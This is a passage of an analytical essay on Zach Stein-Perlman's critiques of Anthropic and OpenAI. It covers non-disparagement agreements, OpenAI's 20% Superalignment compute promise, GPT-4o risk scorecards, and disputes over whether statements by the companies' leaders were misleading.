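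Another commenter thought this was fair because McCandlish had asked for pressure, but added that company staff should be able to discuss one topic without being asked about everything else. Stein-Perlman's choice of requests suggests that he already considered the contracts a fairly small part of what he wanted from Anthropic.

He made that ranking explicit later in 2024 in *Asks for Anthropic*. The main part of the list covers how the company prepares for dangerous models, whether it lets outsiders test them, its security and its lobbying. In the tenth item, the first under the heading "Minor stuff" and next to the bug bounty, he says Anthropic should "fully release everyone" from non-disparagement agreements and stop using them.

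At the top, Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic was "the best frontier AI lab on safety" and that a list for any other company would contain most of the same items and many more. In the main part, he did make a related request, that Anthropic make it easier for employees to say publicly when the company had made a false statement or broken its own procedures. That would help outsiders more than ending non-disparagement agreements, because employees who are free to criticise may still be afraid to, or may be bound by ordinary confidentiality.

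I think there is still a case for ranking the release higher.

Releasing people from Anthropic's non-disparagement clauses has almost no downside, and it improves the evidence for every other judgment about the company, including whether it is the best on safety. If former staff cannot criticise Anthropic, outsiders will tend to rate it too highly.

### Hatfield-Dodds's reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who had seen the list in advance, answered in general terms. He said many of the requests in *Asks for Anthropic* were impossible to carry out. For example, nobody had yet established standards for auditing AI safety, so Anthropic would have to decide who could be an auditor, what access they would have and who could publish what. On other points, he said, the company had usually considered doing more and concluded that it already had the best available balance.

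He also said he felt free to discuss his views in public but found it exhausting. He had to avoid revealing anything confidential, often ran comments past several colleagues, and expected people to treat him as a liar if he misremembered something. He described the community around AI safety as by far the most hostile environment he spent time in.

These points about auditing and why staff say little are reasonable, but they don't apply to the tenth item, since a company can release people from a contract by writing to them.

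Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, blamed Anthropic's leaders for the difficulty. He thought they imposed much more confidentiality than they needed to protect trade secrets, and rarely engaged with critics unless they faced a major embarrassment. He challenged any employee to deny that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had a mutual non-disparagement agreement. Pace believed Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI with serious criticisms and then, unlike Kokotajlo, signed away their freedom to voice them.

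Pace cited McCandlish's mention of mutual agreements, but this is weak support because Nanda's ordinary separation agreement was also mutual. Piper's view that OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements probably covered Anthropic's leaders is better evidence. If Pace was right, some of the people best placed to compare the two companies could not do so publicly.

### Judging a company against the alternative

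Much of the thread was about whether Stein-Perlman should have praised Anthropic at all. He argued that if Anthropic didn't build powerful AI, a company that cared less about safety would. He therefore thought it reasonable to support Anthropic while still wanting it to slow down if it had no competitors. He wrote that it was a mistake to judge a company "in a vacuum".

One commenter who broadly agreed with him put the chance that Anthropic would directly cause an existential catastrophe at perhaps 2–5%. They called this "wildly high" in absolute terms, but thought the risk from other companies was higher. Someone who accepts these estimates can consistently believe both that no company should be allowed to take such a risk and that Anthropic is the best of the companies taking it.

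Adam Scholl objected that Anthropic's plan amounted to periodic "vibe checks", in which staff test a model and see whether they feel worried. Another participant called this description a straw man. A third compared the company to people who pile up uranium beside a city and talk about their detectors and documents but cannot explain how a huge pile could ever be safe. Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic had no "real plan" in this sense, but thought the objection missed the comparison he was making.

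Another critic accepted the comparison but disputed the result, arguing that Anthropic had made the race worse by advancing the frontier and lobbying against regulation, and that its safety work had helped only marginally. This objection is the more important one because Stein-Perlman's argument requires both that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI and that its presence improves the overall outcome. Its presence might not do so if competition from Anthropic makes every other company move faster.

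Another critic said they would find Anthropic's position more plausible if the company publicly admitted that no one, including Anthropic, had a credible plan, and if it asked for the whole industry to stop. The issue is again honesty. Even if the world is better off with Anthropic building AI, that doesn't justify being unclear about the danger or paying people not to criticise the company.

Stein-Perlman said the replies made him sad and distracted, which he called his own fault. He also said he had wanted to avoid creating bad publicity for Anthropic. After two and a half days, he added a note saying the list was fine but publishing it had been "a poor use of everyone's attention".

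### How others used the episode in 2025

The episode later served as evidence both for and against Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of its index of AI companies, lists Anthropic's public renunciation of non-disparagement clauses in July 2024 as the main item in the company's record. For OpenAI, it lists resignations over safety and disputes about non-disparagement and equity. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing its practice, but the entry omits that the renunciation followed Habryka's disclosure.

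The Future of Life Institute also describes a case of severe enforcement at Meta. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, faced a fine of $50,000 each time she broke an order not to disparage the company, according to a British member of parliament. Meta answered that she had signed her agreement voluntarily, which is the same point the startup founder made about severance. The point is true, but it doesn't help members of the public who want to hear what she knows.

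In November 2025 a long LessWrong post cited the concealed clauses as one of several reasons not to trust Anthropic's leadership. It emphasised that the company had acted openly only after Habryka exposed the practice, and repeated his accusation that the word "unclear" was a lie. One critic recommended treating the post as a collection of links and ignoring most of its interpretation. He thought "untrustworthy" meant little without a comparison to other AI companies, or to companies in general. He also disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.

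Hatfield-Dodds replied that working at Anthropic was still a great way to contribute to AI safety, and that most people he talked to thought the situation would be worse without the company. He said he had private information that pointed in a very different direction from the post's evidence. The post's author answered that the subject was whether Anthropic was trustworthy, and that he could imagine a case for working there if its leaders were honest about what they were doing.

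The post also made the new allegation that at least one employee had asked Anthropic to remove the non-disparagement clause and the company had refused. The claim rests on an unnamed source, and Nanda's account neither supports nor contradicts it because he had never asked. If the claim is true, Anthropic's use of the clause was more than an oversight in a lawyer's template, and it comes close to the case that kave had said in 2024 would be "quite bad".

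## Public statements he judged misleading

When former staff can't speak freely, outsiders have to rely more on what a company says about itself. Stein-Perlman checked several statements by OpenAI and Anthropic and thought both companies had given people false impressions, though he criticized OpenAI more harshly.

### The 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team under Sutskever and Leike that would try to solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI within four years. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is the main expense of a company like OpenAI.

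The words "secured to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. The announcement also spread the compute "over the next four years" without giving a schedule. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that, according to one person familiar with the team's work, the team was never told whether this meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

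To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI can do 100 units of computing in the first year and its capacity doubles every year. Over four years, it would do 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
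| 20% of one year's 2023 capacity, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly left to the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI had promised a fixed amount, as in the last two rows, and that the promise, read literally, did not require it to use any of that amount for safety until 2027. In the example, OpenAI could supply all 20 units in 2027 by using its whole capacity for safety for nine days.

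Most people thought the promise was much bigger. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described it as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. The senators who wrote to OpenAI in summer 2024 made the same mistake when they asked whether it would honour the commitment. OpenAI answered that it had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured". This was accurate, but a reader who didn't know about the limit would probably miss it. Stein-Perlman called the sentence "close to the maximally misleading way" to describe the promise.

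He argued that a company is "kinda culpable" if its announcement is confusing, most people are confused by it, and the company doesn't correct them. The rule is less harsh here than it would be for every misunderstanding on the internet, because this one appeared in a question from senators and OpenAI could have cleared it up in one sentence.

### What the Superalignment team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed the team's regular allocation every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity in between. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

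Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources thought the problem had got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried to fire Altman. Another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The sources stayed anonymous, some because they feared losing vested equity. OpenAI's exit agreements therefore made it harder to find out whether the company was keeping its promise on compute.

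In its letter to the senators, OpenAI said its compute commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and Altman tweeted the same. Stein-Perlman called this "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. He admitted that he hadn't found a fully explicit quote saying so.

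He later posted a clarification. In another passage of the announcement, OpenAI had promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI was therefore right that the compute was not reserved for one team.

But OpenAI's version was also wrong, because "AI safety" covers much more than superintelligence alignment. Stein-Perlman's examples were making current models behave well and the near-term work of OpenAI's other safety teams. If such work counted, OpenAI could meet the target partly by relabelling work it had to do anyway to sell its products.

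The clarification weakens the charge of gaslighting, since part of what people remembered was wrong. Stein-Perlman still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment by giving the team neither the compute nor a plan for when the compute would arrive. I agree, because it is hard to believe that a company is seriously trying to devote a fifth of its 2023 compute to a problem if it keeps turning down requests for compute from the team that is its main bet on that problem.

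A later New Yorker investigation found that the team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, since 1.3% of the four-year total would satisfy it in the example above. But an even spread would have meant 5% in the first year, so the figure fits the promise only if OpenAI planned to leave most of the compute to the end, and it disbanded the team after ten months.

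The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to keep the promise as written. To check, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much has since gone to superintelligence alignment.

### The missing scores for GPT-4o

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release them. Under the version in force when GPT-4o came out, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, such as cybersecurity, before and after adding safeguards. It promised to keep a public scorecard with the rating for every category.

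When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories". Stein-Perlman suspected OpenAI hadn't decided between low and medium in some categories. OpenAI later added a "Risk Scorecard" near the bottom of its page on the model, with a single overall rating of medium before and after safeguards.

The overall rating was the highest rating in any category. Readers could work out that GPT-4o was medium in at least one category and no worse in the others, but not which or how many categories were medium. OpenAI had also said nothing about how it had tested the model.

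Stein-Perlman cared less about the missing scores than about OpenAI's failure to admit they were missing. If the company had said it was behind schedule and explained its plan, he wrote, "that would probably be fine". Instead it took credit for carrying out the policy.

Five days after his complaint, OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, a report on the model's testing and risks. It contained the results and the promised scorecard, except for a row on "unknown unknowns" that he said had never made sense to him. He added an update beginning "yay OpenAI" to his post, though he still wanted more detail on the tests.

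He was also fairly relaxed about a report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's testing. He thought a company could safely test a slightly earlier version of a model if it left a large enough margin for the final one to be more capable. But he was concerned that OpenAI's framework seemed to depend on testing the final model. After rereading the wording, he added that this might be ambiguous, because OpenAI had explicitly promised tests at every doubling of effective training compute but perhaps only implied that it would test every final model.

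OpenAI later tested an early version of its o1 model that did worse on some tests than o1-preview, which it had released. Stein-Perlman thought this way of testing could miss a dangerous model, but he praised the company for "honestly publishing eval results that don't look good".

### The "medium" threshold

In a May 2024 blog post and a tweet that summer, OpenAI said it would not release a model that crossed a "medium" risk threshold until it had added sufficient safeguards. Stein-Perlman pointed out that this was false, because OpenAI's framework required safeguards only if a model reached "high".

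A commenter replied that the framework allowed OpenAI to release only models rated "medium" or below, which sounded like the same rule. Stein-Perlman answered that this confused the medium threshold with the zone above it. A model crosses the medium threshold when its rating goes from low to medium, and OpenAI could still release it without safeguards until it crossed the high threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium, for example, even before safeguards.

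The difference mattered because the high thresholds were alarming. In cybersecurity, for example, a model could reach "high" by finding and developing valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI could release a model just short of this with no safeguards, while telling the public it would step in one level earlier.

Stein-Perlman nevertheless thought OpenAI had made a mistake. He doubted that it had lied, because it had little to gain and anyone could catch the lie by reading the framework. He guessed that its staff had mixed up the threshold and the zone, just as the commenter had.

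This is a good argument, and the commenter's confusion supports it by showing how easily a careful reader could make the same mistake. But it doesn't excuse OpenAI for getting its own safety policy wrong twice, and Stein-Perlman said the company should "really do better".

### Whether Anthropic publishes its safety research

In 2024 Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic didn't seem to have committed to publishing its safety research. It had a huge safety team but published only about five papers that year, plus a report on testing. He inferred that it was probably withholding a lot of research, especially on preventing misuse and on making models' safeguards harder to get around.

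Anthropic's cofounders had given a different impression on podcasts. Daniela Amodei said, "we publish our safety research." Chris Olah said the company planned to share its safety work with the world and did not want to "hoard safety knowledge." Nick Joseph went furthest, saying Anthropic gave other companies "all the safety research we've done" in as much detail as possible so they could reproduce it.

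Stein-Perlman thought Joseph's claim seemed false, but "it's just a podcast so that's not so bad". Listeners should expect less precision from a conversation than from a letter to the Senate. He also recorded a more careful remark by Olah that would not have misled listeners on its own. Olah had said that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI progress.

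The evidence that Anthropic was holding research back is indirect, and commenters suggested several innocent reasons for the small number of papers. They said that good research takes time and that some results would be dangerous to publish, such as a list of tricks that get models to explain how to breed antibiotic-resistant bacteria. One commenter had heard that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and discretion to decide what was safe to release. Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, gave only a 17% chance that in four years it would be clear to him that Anthropic had been withholding research to win the race, partly because he expected the question to remain unclear.

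Stein-Perlman replied that if checking was the bottleneck, Anthropic should either decide what to publish or have more of its researchers work on things it could safely share. He also suggested sharing sensitive work privately with other AI companies. That would avoid most of the danger of publication, and Anthropic would lose little except a commercial advantage.

### The reported promise not to advance the frontier

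A more serious dispute was over whether Anthropic had promised not to release models significantly better than everyone else's. Such a promise would have mattered to people who feared Anthropic would speed up the race between AI companies.

Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that Dario Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder and Anthropic investor, the impression that the company had made this commitment. Stein-Perlman thought this was "definitely Anthropic's vibe around 2022", but "not a hard public commitment". In a footnote, he cited a statement by Hatfield-Dodds that Anthropic wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities or intensifying the race. He also relied on sources he couldn't make public.

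The writer Gwern reported a similar conversation with Amodei from October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. He thought the first two generations of Claude fit this policy, since even the second was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it "sets new industry benchmarks". A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the company, contrasted this claim with what Moskovitz had heard and treated it as evidence that Amodei had lied to an investor.

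There is also evidence that no such promise existed. An Anthropic employee said that while researching the company's strategy before joining, they never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. They remembered a vaguer commitment, like thinking carefully about when to release models. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* had asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release.

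This answer rules out the defence, suggested by some commenters, that Claude 3 was only a small step forward and so didn't "meaningfully" advance the frontier. If Anthropic itself thought the model was noticeably ahead, it is hard to argue that it kept the promise Moskovitz described. Its defenders then have to say that Anthropic never made the promise or was no longer bound by it.

Two people came away from conversations with Amodei with the same impression, which is fairly strong evidence that he said something like it, though it would be stronger if Gwern had given his account before Moskovitz's became public. But both could have mistaken a description of current plans for a commitment. One LessWrong participant guessed that Anthropic at first intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it forward much, and that this changed in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps after ChatGPT came out.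 This seems to me the most likely explanation, because it fits Gwern's conversation, which took place a month before ChatGPT's release, and doesn't require anyone to have lied.

Even so, Anthropic may have benefited from the impression after it stopped being accurate. Another LessWrong participant listed possible explanations, ranging from listeners reading too much into what Amodei said to Amodei lying outright. They argued that even honest but poor communication is a serious failing in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

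Stein-Perlman was milder, allowing that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound but calling it "quite disappointing" that the company hadn't cleared the matter up. *Asks for Anthropic* lists his request for a clarification under "Minor stuff". Elsewhere he wrote that in Anthropic's place he would explain why releasing frontier models was fine, acknowledge that the company might have made commitments about this in the past, and state that any such commitments no longer had force. Staff from 2022 could then discuss who had told whom what without worrying about misstating current policy. One reader objected that Anthropic's investors might not like the company to talk about avoiding a race.

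### How he judged these statements

Stein-Perlman never wrote down rules for what counts as misleading, but he used similar standards in all these cases.

He cared about the impression a statement left as well as its literal truth. He objected on these grounds to Altman's statement about vested equity and later to OpenAI's letter about the 20%. In *Asks for Anthropic*, he held Anthropic to the same standard, asking it to avoid giving people "excessively optimistic impressions" of its research on how models work internally. McCandlish's word "unclear" would also be misleading by that standard.

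One commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* more cynically proposed that, unless readers can see how they would sue a company or get a regulator to fine it, they should treat its promise as a statement of what it currently expects to want to do, provided that doing so isn't hard or costly. This would protect readers from disappointment, and it is probably good advice for an investor. But if everyone adopted it, companies would lose little by breaking their word.

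When judging intent, Stein-Perlman asked what a company could gain from a false statement and how easily people would catch it. He wasn't entirely consistent, since he called OpenAI's letter about the 20% gaslighting and its tweet a mistake, though anyone could check the letter against the original announcement and the tweet against the Preparedness Framework. The best justification is that OpenAI had much more to gain from the letter, because senators were asking about a promise it had reportedly failed to keep.

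He was most forgiving when a company admitted that it had fallen short. Outsiders can apply this standard without guessing at anyone's motives. He used it on Anthropic too, complaining in *Asks for Anthropic* that the company had quietly raised the level of autonomous capability at which its RSP required stronger safeguards, without officially updating the policy. He added that he hadn't tried hard to investigate the matter.
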